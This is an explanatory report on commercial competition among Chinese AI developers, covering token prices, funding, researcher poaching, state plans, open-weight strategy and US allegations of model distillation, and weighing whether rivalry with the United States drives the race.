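# Commercial competition among Chinese AI developers, and whether it depends on rivalry with the United States

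## The Chinese developers and what it means for them to race

More than a dozen companies in China compete to build, publish and sell large language models, which write text and computer code on request. The best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu. They undercut one another's prices, hire one another's researchers and release new models within days of each other. One of the two main explanations is that the Chinese market alone produces this behaviour, because many able firms sell similar products to customers who can easily switch. The other is rivalry with the United States, through American restrictions on China and a desire among Chinese companies and officials to overtake American developers.

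China has more AI developers than the United States, at least among companies that give their models away. Jernite, Chen and colleagues, in *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries, counted the organisations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025 on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) Fifteen were Chinese, four American and eight from elsewhere. The count leaves out American companies that do not publish their largest models, so it is a poor measure of how many firms can build models of this size.

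### Basic terms

Developers measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, which are units of text about the length of a word or part of one. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost about $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $50 from Fable, made by the American company Anthropic (Gordon 2026, *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*). Chinese use grew from 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to the country's data regulator (Gordon 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*).

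Businesses mostly buy tokens through an API, a paid connection that lets their software send requests to a model run by its developer or a cloud company. A firm that builds a customer-service assistant this way never has a copy of the model.

Anyone may download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them under the developer's licence. Many licences require no payment, but some set conditions. A company that hosts Kimi K3 commercially must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once it has earned more than $20 million within twelve months, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*. A closed, or proprietary, model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers can use it only through an app or an API.

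Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which lets a follower cheaply acquire some of a leader's ability. American companies attribute much of Chinese models' performance to distillation. Jernite and colleagues disagree, because the companies' own accounts show that Chinese developers had little access to American models. This counts against the stronger versions of the claim, but a modest number of well-chosen outputs can still teach a model a good deal.

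US export controls, tightened since October 2022, limit Chinese access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese developers get by with domestic chips (mostly Huawei's), data centres abroad and American hardware bought on the grey market.

### What pays for the models

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu had large businesses before they had language models, and those businesses can cover losses that would bankrupt a smaller firm. Alibaba is the clearest case because it publishes its accounts. From July to September 2026, its AI laboratory and apps took in 4.4 billion yuan (about $660 million) and made an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Over the same months, its cloud division, which rents out computing power and sells AI services, made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, and adjusted profit in its e-commerce business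 more than tripled (程, 2026, *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*). Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models with open weights. Its latest large model, Qwen4-Max, came out in September.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, keeps most of its models closed and competes through its apps. Zhu's *China's AI app market* (2026) found that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had about twice as many monthly users as the next Chinese app in March 2026, though Alibaba's Qwen app was growing fastest. Doubao had passed 200 million daily users by September, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). In the first half of 2026 the app brought in less than a million yuan a day, mostly in shopping commissions, while its computing cost tens of millions of yuan a day, according to 信報's *字節跳動丨豆包傳每日收入不足百萬 重心轉企業服務*. The cost is an estimate from public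 API prices, assumed margins and users' habits, but even if it is far off, the app would still be losing a lot of money.

ByteDance can afford this. It made a net profit of $20 billion in the same half-year, slightly less than a year earlier, as its AI spending rose, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. It also sells AI to businesses. *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that its AI revenue was running at about $4 billion a year by July, the largest figure any Chinese company had publicly claimed. Its video generator, Seedance, accounted for about half of that, according to 信報. The other platforms have also moved towards office tools, after spending billions of yuan to win consumers, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech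 Giants Pivot to Office AI*.

Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging app that over a billion people use, and has been slower than Alibaba and ByteDance in AI. Its best product so far is an office assistant, WorkBuddy. Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* reported that WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users in early November 2026 and runs partly on outside models, including those of its rival DeepSeek. Tencent has also invested about 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026). Baidu, the search company, ranked behind ByteDance and Alibaba in sales of models to businesses in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025).

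The start-ups have no older business to fund them. Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) took in 724 million yuan in 2025 and lost 4.7 billion. MiniMax took in $79 million, 70 per cent of it from outside China, and made an adjusted loss of $250 million. Investors cover these losses. Competing with the platforms for consumers can hurt such firms. Monthly users of Moonshot's Kimi assistant fell from 36 million in November 2024 to under 10 million in September 2025, according to Caixin Global. Moonshot put most of its effort into the underlying models, and by June 2026 API sales made up over 70 per cent of its revenue, according to *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026). StepFun has a less prominent business supplying models to the phone makers Honor, OPPO and ZTE. Two other start-ups of the same generation, 01.AI and Baichuan, stopped or cut back training general models in 2024 and turned to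 particular industries.

DeepSeek fits neither group. Liang Wenfeng built it out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and for its first years it had no outside investors. It now does, but Liang contributed the largest share of its 2026 funding round and keeps control. Nearly all its revenue comes from its API. The chatbot that made it famous is free and carries no advertising.

Companies from other industries keep entering the race. Xiaomi makes phones, Meituan delivers food and miHoYo makes video games. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likened them to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games deciding to take on OpenAI. By mid-July 2026 Xiaomi already had a model among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one connection. Meituan announced that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion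 parameters, entirely on Chinese chips.

Most revenue figures for the start-ups are run rates, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, so they need some care. Zhipu took in 954 million yuan, about $140 million, in the first half of 2026, yet gave its "ARR" in August as $1.6 billion. According to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, neither Zhipu nor MiniMax has made clear whether its ARR is annual recurring revenue, which traditionally counts subscriptions, or annual run rate, which counts any recent sale. DeepSeek's revenue for January to July was 475 million yuan, about $70 million. In September Liang gave investors a run rate of $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. The fast growth is real, but customers who pay by the token can also leave quickly. Zhipu's latest figure in the table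 comes from 张's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*.

| Developer | What pays for its models | Model family | Weights | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud | Qwen | Mostly open | 17.9bn yuan from AI-related products, July–Sept 2026 | 饶 |
| ByteDance | Video apps, advertising | Doubao | Mostly closed | Over 200m daily Doubao users, Sept 2026 | TechNode |
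| Tencent | Games, WeChat | Hunyuan | Some open | Over 10m daily WorkBuddy users, Nov 2026 | Yicai Global |
| Baidu | Search | ERNIE | Some open | Behind ByteDance and Alibaba in model sales to businesses, first half of 2025 | Caixin Global |
| Moonshot | Investors, API | Kimi | Open, with licence conditions | Over $1bn annual recurring revenue, Aug 2026 | 杨 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Investors, API | GLM | Mostly open | $1.8bn run rate, Sept 2026 | 张 |
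| MiniMax | Investors, apps, API | MiniMax | Some open | Over $800m "ARR", Aug 2026 | 晚点LatePost |
| StepFun | Investors, phone makers | Step | Some open | 29 models released by end of 2025 | Caixin Global |
| DeepSeek | Founder, investors, API | DeepSeek | Open | $1bn run rate, Sept 2026 | The Information |
| Xiaomi | Phones | MiMo | Some open | In OpenRouter's top ten, July 2026 | Gordon |
| Meituan | Food delivery | LongCat | Some open | 1.6tn-parameter model, July 2026 | Gordon |
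| miHoYo | Video games | In development | – | – | The Information |

### Three things called a race

Press coverage uses "race" for at least three kinds of rivalry. In price competition, developers try to charge less than others for similar models. In release competition, they try to publish new models sooner and more often. In the capability race, they try to build the most powerful model, regardless of what it costs to use or how few people use it. The three often overlap, since a better model published early also attracts customers, but a company can compete in one without competing in another.

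DeepSeek, for example, competed in the capability race in 2026 but put little effort into the other two for most of the year. It was quiet in the first months of the year while competitors released models. Moonshot brought out Kimi K2.5 in January, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. In August DeepSeek raised its API prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their earlier level, the opposite of what a company in a price war would do. Liang told investors the following month that customers had stayed and that increasing revenue was not a priority. 张 reported that over 70 per cent of the company's computing power went to training new models and less than 30 per cent to running existing ones for customers.

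Even after the increase, DeepSeek's models were among the cheapest from any major developer, and competitors still had to take its prices into account. But in the first seven months of the year, DeepSeek kept about 83 per cent of its API revenue after the direct cost of running the models, not counting the cost of training them. It could charge low prices because its models are cheap to run. A company can therefore put pressure on competitors' prices without selling at a loss, so a low price alone is weak evidence that a firm is fighting for market share.

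### The question

If pressure from the United States and the wish to beat it both disappeared, which of price competition, release competition and the capability race would continue, and how fast?

Pressure here means American government actions, mainly export controls but also limits on Chinese access to American models and capital. The wish to beat the United States is a motive, which founders, investors and officials may each have to different degrees. American companies would still be competitors if the two governments had no quarrel. MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad, would still compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers, just as it competes with Zhipu.

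The question is about speed because a yes or no could mislead. Without American rivalry, Moonshot might well keep publishing new models, but every six months instead of every three. The answer may also depend on the kind of race. Price competition needs little more than several sellers with similar goods. Training a model at the frontier, meaning one that matches the most capable models of its time, costs so much that somebody must have a strong reason to pay for it, and that reason need not be commercial or national. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly assured investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Such an ambition could outlast both the price war and the rivalry with the United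 States.

Whether competition among Chinese developers depends on rivalry with the United States affects which policies could slow unsafe releases. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, and a developer that expects a competitor's release within weeks may lose customers by waiting. If domestic competition is enough to make developers rush, easing tension between the two countries would not by itself slow unsafe releases, because Zhipu would still be competing with Moonshot. Slowing them would take rules inside China that applied to every developer at the same time, so that none lost customers by testing longer. If rivalry with the United States drives the capability race, diplomacy could achieve more, because an agreement between the governments would weaken the reason for building the most powerful models quickly. The timing of a release matters more for open-weight models than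 for closed ones, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can switch off a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one that people have already downloaded.

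## The case that the home market alone would keep them racing

Much of the case for the domestic explanation comes from David Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), an essay in War on the Rocks, an American national security magazine. Lin, a former CIA analyst, argues that market forces drive China's rise in AI as much as the state does. He is responding to a common assumption in Washington that Chinese AI companies advance mainly because Beijing directs them to.

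That does not go as far as saying the home market alone would be enough. Lin also compares the market's influence with that of the Chinese state, not with that of American rivalry, and a founder can ignore Beijing's plans and still want to beat OpenAI. But the essay's facts fit a stronger argument, in which American developers play no part. A developer pays for training before it sells anything. After that, any price above the cost of running the model helps recover that expense, so a firm whose model is much like its competitors' has a reason to undercut them. It can escape this price competition by training a better model and charging more until the others catch up. Each firm therefore keeps training, and none stays ahead for long.

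### Three forms of involution

*Neijuan*, or involution, is the Chinese word for competition in which everyone spends more effort and nobody gains. Lin finds it in price wars, the poaching of researchers and rivalry between provinces. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Companies hire one another's best researchers instead of training new ones, which is easy because the leading firms are all within a two-hour flight of each other. More than thirty provincial governments back AI companies of their own, and Anhui justifies its development plan by citing competition with other regions.

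Provincial backing is public money, so it does not fit neatly into an argument about markets. It is still a domestic cause, because officials in Anhui are trying to outdo those in other provinces. The price wars have also been less relentless than Lin expected. In a June 2026 essay, Lin predicted another round of cuts "with no price floor in sight", but DeepSeek raised its prices two months later.

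### Cars and food delivery

China has had price wars like this before. *China's AI Dragons Risk Choking Each Other* (Thorbecke, 2025) compares AI with electric cars and food delivery, where many companies rushed into a new business and undercut one another. If those price wars didn't depend on rivalry with the United States, competition in AI may not either.

The number of firms is roughly comparable across these industries. Dozens of car brands have been fighting over prices since 2023, according to Arab News' *What is ‘involution’, China’s race-to-the-bottom competition trend?*. Food delivery has fewer companies because its price wars drove out the smaller ones. Lin counts 5,100 AI firms in China, but a recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) says only about a dozen can keep paying for large-scale pre-training, the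 first and most expensive stage of building a model.

AI models are probably less alike than the products in the other two industries. A Caixin Global (2025) commentary blamed the car industry's troubles partly on undifferentiated products, and a meal is the same whichever app delivers it. Customers can switch between AI models just as easily, but in July 2026 Moonshot was charging about 17 times as much as DeepSeek for the same amount of output. It could not have done so if buyers thought the two models were interchangeable.

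Among 33 listed Chinese carmakers, the median net profit margin fell from 2.7 per cent in 2019 to 0.83 per cent in 2024, according to Arab News. *China rushes to stem price war in autos* (Chan, 2026) cites an industry official's estimate that the price war wiped out 471 billion yuan ($68 billion) in output value over three years. In food delivery, Thorbecke found bubble tea selling for as little as 1.68 yuan, less than 25 US cents, which can hardly have covered the cost of the drink and the courier.

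Zhipu's position looks far worse, because it lost 6.5 yuan for every yuan of sales in 2025. The loss came mainly from building its next model rather than from low prices. Zhipu's results show that it spent more than four times its revenue on research and development, but kept 41 per cent of its revenue after the direct cost of providing its services. It therefore makes money on what it sells, unlike a carmaker in a price war, which earns too little on each car.

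Cars are a poor example of a purely commercial price war. Tesla was one of the competitors, although as a carmaker rather than a national rival. The state's role in the industry is a more serious problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the excess in electric cars, batteries and solar panels to a surge of investment in industries that Beijing had named as strategic and that local governments wanted to be seen supporting. RAND's *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China* (2025) likewise blames the structure of China's political economy, and therefore expects any relief from the government's campaign against involution to be brief. Car factories also have too much capacity, according to an analysis in China Leadership Monitor, while AI developers are short of computing power and demand for it is growing fast.

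Food delivery is the better precedent, because Beijing was not promoting it as a strategic industry. Alibaba and Meituan fought a price war there, and both now develop AI models. Their record makes it plausible that Chinese companies would compete on AI prices without any American involvement. It is much weaker evidence that they would also race to build more capable models, because delivering food at a loss takes a lot of money but no new science.

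### Pressure from investors

The better evidence for a home-grown capability race is what investors pay for. Zhipu raised HK$4.3 billion (about $550 million) at a valuation of $6.6 billion when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to Mak. MiniMax followed the same month and expected to raise about HK$3.8 billion after costs (Liao, 2025, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*). Zhipu set aside about 70 per cent of its proceeds for developing general-purpose models, according to Caixin Global (2025), and MiniMax about 90 per cent for research and development.

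Both companies disclosed heavy losses before they listed. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million. MiniMax's *Accountants’ Report on Historical Financial Information* shows a loss of $512 million in the first nine months of that year on revenue of $53 million. About $313 million of this was an accounting effect of MiniMax's preferred shares, which count as a debt to investors. As the company became more valuable, that debt grew, and the increase was recorded as a loss. The remaining loss of about $199 million better reflects how the business was doing. The gap was wider for the whole of 2025, when MiniMax lost 12.76 billion yuan with such effects and 1.92 billion without them, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

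MiniMax held about $1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2025. Its operations had used $209 million in the previous nine months, so it could have continued at that pace for more than three years. It was already shifting spending towards research in those nine months, cutting selling costs by 26 per cent from a year earlier and raising research and development spending by 30 per cent. After the listing it spent faster, and its adjusted loss more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard. Zhipu's research spending rose by 37 per cent over the same period, to 2.1 billion yuan, as Mo and Baptista reported. Both companies seem to have wanted the money they raised more to keep up with competitors than to survive.

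Moonshot's fundraising shows how much a strong model is worth to investors. By June 2026 the company was seeking its third round of funding in six months, at a valuation of $30 billion, seven times its valuation at the start of that period, according to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026). It had hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion, but after Kimi K3 came out in July it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. In October Moonshot closed another round at a valuation of $50 billion, according to the Thai news site Post Today (2026).

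A year earlier Moonshot had been losing users fast. 01.AI and Baichuan had cut back on general models, but Moonshot put 80 per cent of its effort into basic model research, according to Caixin Global. It won back investors and paying customers with the models that followed.

A start-up with a weak model can lose customers, staff and funding in quick succession. Businesses that pay by the token can move to a competitor at once. Employees own options that lose value when the company does, and recruiters know this. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an employee of one leading start-up described several calls a week from headhunters who talked about the firm's share price, its long hours and the employee's health. In 2025, as some start-ups cut back their general models, their engineers left for ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026). With fewer good researchers,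 the next model is likely to be worse, and new investors are harder to find.

Even DeepSeek came under this pressure. Liang Wenfeng told investors that the company did not exist to maximise profit, and that the gains from AI would be large enough that it did not need to rush to win customers, according to 中华网's *梁文锋：不追求成为下一个字节或腾讯* (2026). But in 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside round, including 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. The round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion), as Jiang reported.

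DeepSeek reportedly raised the money largely to keep its researchers from leaving for competitors, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). A funding round puts a price on a company's shares, so employees can see what their options are worth. Commercial investors got no votes, unlike a state-backed AI fund, and agreed not to sell for five years, so they have little power to push Liang towards quick profits. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026) reports that a second round, still closing in November, brought in more than 100 billion yuan at a valuation above 500 billion.

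### Poaching

Companies pay so much for a few researchers because those researchers know what 智能涌现 calls the "recipe": how large to make a model, how to mix its training data and which methods have already failed. A full training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so preventing one bad experiment may justify several years of a researcher's pay. One headhunter estimated that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training.

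Pay has risen at every level. An ordinary model researcher now expects more than 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million a year earlier. Doctoral interns in the most sought-after areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Each large company has perhaps ten to twenty people earning more than 10 million yuan a year. The highest reported figure is for Guo Daya, a leading author of DeepSeek's R1 model, whose pay at ByteDance could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*). That figure comes from unnamed sources and depends on the value of stock options. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) is the source for Luo Fuli's pay at Xiaomi.

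| Researcher | From | To | When | Reported yearly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou Chang | Alibaba | ByteDance | Second half of 2024 | Over 10m yuan | 智能涌现 |
| Luo Fuli | DeepSeek | Xiaomi | Nov 2025 | About 10m yuan | 万 |
| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek | Tencent | Late 2025 | – | 冯 |
| Guo Daya | DeepSeek | ByteDance | April 2026 | Up to 100m yuan | Wang |
| Cheng Yean | Zhipu | Moonshot | 2026 | – | 智能涌现 |
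| Feng Jiashi | ByteDance | Tencent | By Nov 2026 | – | ChinaTechNews |

Competitors now poach staff from ByteDance, long the most generous employer. Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, its model team, within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Until then, Tencent had mostly stayed out of the contest to build leading models, according to Osawa, Liu and Yang in *Tencent Poaches ByteDance Researchers as China AI Race Heats Up*. Someone at another large company told 智能涌现 that the company had listed a competitor's ten most important people and approached them all. It encouraged those who would not change employers to found start-ups and offered to find them investors, since the competitor would lose them either way. ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if the other leaves. Semafor reported that it also gives its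 AI staff special stock options.

These moves help competitors catch up. Zhou Chang's work on models that handle images and video laid the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's successful video generator. Cheng Yean, who had been a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, later worked on Kimi K3's coding abilities, an area where Zhipu was strong. Poaching also adds to price competition, because companies that know the same methods build similar models and have less to compete on besides price.

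The losses are smaller than stories about famous researchers can make them seem. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model marked ten of nearly 300 authors, about 3 per cent, as having left, although 万 notes that they came from four of the company's main lines of research. According to 冯, departures have become rare since the first funding round, so the options seem to have worked.

### Whether it could have begun without American models

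Fierce competition in China is weaker evidence about how the competition began. *AI人才3次大迁徙* (徐, 2026) dates the current wave of large models to about three and a half years before August 2026, which is early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhipu AI's prospectus says the company began earlier, in 2019, with the aim of pursuing AGI in China, and it published a model with 130 billion parameters in 2022. But OpenAI had already shown with GPT-3, in 2020, what a model of that size could do. Zhipu's revenue in 2022 was only 57 million yuan, so it was hardly responding to demand from Chinese customers.

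Sales at home do not explain the later spending either. Zhipu's prospectus put the Chinese market for large language models at 5.3 billion yuan in 2024, and Zhipu alone spent 2.2 billion on research and development that year. Investors were betting on future growth, which the prospectus forecast would bring the market to 101 billion yuan by 2030. The rapid growth of OpenAI and Anthropic was probably the best reason to believe in it. Investors also judge Chinese models by American ones. Much of the excitement about Kimi K3 came from how close it was to OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models.

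Chinese developers have also taken methods and people from the United States. Lin, whose argument is about markets, accepts that Chinese companies distil American models and smuggle chips. Wu Yonghui, who leads ByteDance's model team, worked on Gemini at Google, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. Thorbecke thinks competition at home has done more than industrial policy, but also credits American restrictions with making Chinese companies more inventive and more careful about costs.

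The home market alone was probably not enough to start the competition, at least in its present form, but this does not show that rivalry between the two countries explains it. Zhipu could have learned from GPT-3, and Moonshot could measure itself against Anthropic, even if Washington and Beijing were on excellent terms. Now that a dozen developers have funding and trained staff and hire from one another, price competition would very likely continue without further American progress. The capability race would probably continue too, but more slowly, because Chinese developers would have to find out for themselves which expensive experiments were worth paying for.

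## The case that rivalry with the United States drives the race

Competition at home explains well why a dozen Chinese developers undercut one another, but it explains less well why they all chose to build such expensive models. Many people in Washington think rivalry with the United States explains that choice. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) describes the two countries as "locked in a contest" over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades.

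People who think rivalry with the United States drives the race give three main reasons, any of which could be true without the others. They say that the Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI, that open-weight models strengthen Chinese industry as a whole, and that Chinese developers build what American ones have already shown to be possible.

### What Beijing has asked for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets for three dates. In the plan, the cabinet described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and admitted that China was behind the developed countries in core algorithms, high-end chips and skilled people (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

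| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150bn yuan | Over 1tn yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400bn yuan | Over 5tn yuan |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1tn yuan | Over 10tn yuan |

These are national targets, and the instructions to companies were much vaguer. The State Council wanted some companies to become world leaders in drones and speech recognition, to help write international standards and to build open-source platforms for smaller firms. Under a principle that DigiChina translates as "Market-Dominant", companies were to choose their own technology. The government was giving little thought to language models. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that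 Chinese leaders then thought of AI mostly as a set of separate uses, such as surveillance and factory automation.

The plan did not start the industry either, since China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, according to Triolo and Goodrich (2018) in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. The plan's effect on Washington may be easier to trace than its effect on Alibaba. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the plan's publication, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

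In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee issued its proposal for the newer plan, the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), which called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in technologies for which China depends on other countries. Trivium China's *Beijing vows “extraordinary measures” for tech self-sufficiency* (2025) said it was unclear what these measures would be. AI is not on the list of fields they cover, although people often cite the phrase as evidence of a national drive in AI. The list includes integrated circuits, machine tools, system software and biomanufacturing, according to *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), a translation by CSET at Georgetown University. The measures therefore matter to a company like Moonshot mainly because they may one day bring it better Chinese chips.

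Later in the proposal, the Central Committee calls for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technology, but it gives more space to "AI+", a campaign to spread AI through industry, science and public services. It also wants companies to lead research consortia and spend more on basic research, and offers larger tax deductions in return. The draft of the full plan also mentioned paths to "general artificial intelligence", although Luong explains that the Chinese term means broadly capable systems and does not imply human-level ability.

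The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* gives the document more weight, arguing that five-year plans guide corporate strategy as well as government policy, and that the industries they feature get preferential finance. A company that wants official favour does have good reason to read the plan closely. But the Central Committee also promised to "comprehensively rectify rat race competition", CSET's translation of the phrase for involution. It wants China to lead in AI without Chinese companies ruining one another in the process.

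National feeling may matter more than any document. Many Chinese people regard the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as heroes who defend the country's pride, according to an article on openDemocracy, which links this to memories of China's humiliation by foreign powers. This reputation may help a founder hire and raise money. It is harder to tell whether national feeling motivates the founders themselves, because a patriotic reputation is also good for business.

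### Open models as national strategy

Luong argues in *Two Loops* that China could win the contest without having the best models. The argument involves two cycles, one in software and one in factories.

The software cycle begins when a developer publishes a model's weights. Other companies adapt the model instead of paying to train their own, and many publish the result, which others then improve. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had adapted from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. By the end of that year, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. A newcomer with a popular open model also finds it easier to attract staff, investors and customers.

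The second cycle begins when manufacturers, logistics firms and robot makers start using these models. Their machines produce data that nobody could collect from the internet. Engineers use the data to improve the models, which can then do harder jobs and produce better data. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras feed an AI system that inspects products. The factory cut its repair rate by 20 per cent and saves over a million yuan a year.

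Small models connect the two cycles. The software cycle supplies them for almost any task, and China has more factories to use them in than any other country. A factory does not need a highly capable model to spot faulty parts, and Luong cites researchers at Nvidia, the American chip designer, who found that small models can cost 10 to 30 times less than the most capable ones. Because small models also run on modest hardware, American chip controls, which target the training of very large models, do little to stop the second cycle. Luong concludes that China could gain a lasting industrial advantage even if its best models stay behind.

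The Chinese state has backed open-source software since the early 2000s, when it paid for a Chinese alternative to Microsoft Windows, and it made open source a principle of the 2017 plan. The number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American number grew from 213 to 622. Luong writes that the growth in Chinese models corresponds with state support, but this correlation does not show that the support caused the growth. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models. Luong leaves open whether China chose the open-source approach or fell back on it because it lacked chips.

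The factory cycle strengthens China's base models only if companies share their data, and so far they seem to share little. A manufacturer that downloads Qwen can keep everything its machines record, so its own copy improves while Alibaba's next model may not. Luong quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, who complained in April 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered". The government had set up a national platform for registering public data the month before, and also pays for large open datasets.

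Luong also concedes that the popularity of Chinese models had not yet led to popular products. American chatbots received 93 per cent of visits to the leading chatbots' websites in August 2025. Software developers have adopted Chinese models faster than consumers have. By early September 2026, weekly use of Chinese models on OpenRouter had exceeded that of American models for 19 weeks running, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

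Even if Luong is right, the argument explains cheap, widely used models much better than it explains the capability race. A government that cared mainly about factories would have little reason to want a dozen companies each training a trillion-parameter model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise argues that Beijing's priorities and the industry's constraints push developers towards other kinds of progress.

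### Following American models

The capability race fits better with the idea that Chinese developers follow American ones, since they often choose the same targets. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reports that most Chinese developers built models with billions of parameters in 2023 and 2024, but by June 2026 were moving to more than a trillion to narrow the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba reached that size in September 2025 and DeepSeek in April 2026.

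Chinese developers have also borrowed American methods, although the borrowing now goes both ways. Luong credits DeepSeek's R1 model with popularizing among open developers very large "mixture of experts" models, in which only part of the model works on each token. DeepSeek did not invent this design, which leading American models now use too.

The most heated dispute is over training data. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models by training on the outputs. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House accused mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

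On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. They also alleged that the companies had spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection.

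China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Chen and Li report that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to act against Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American firms train on the outputs of Chinese models.

Chen and Li complain that the agencies offered no evidence. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, so the advisory is at least specific enough to dispute. The ministry mostly defended distillation as a practice. It did not explicitly deny that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and they probably did so on a large scale.

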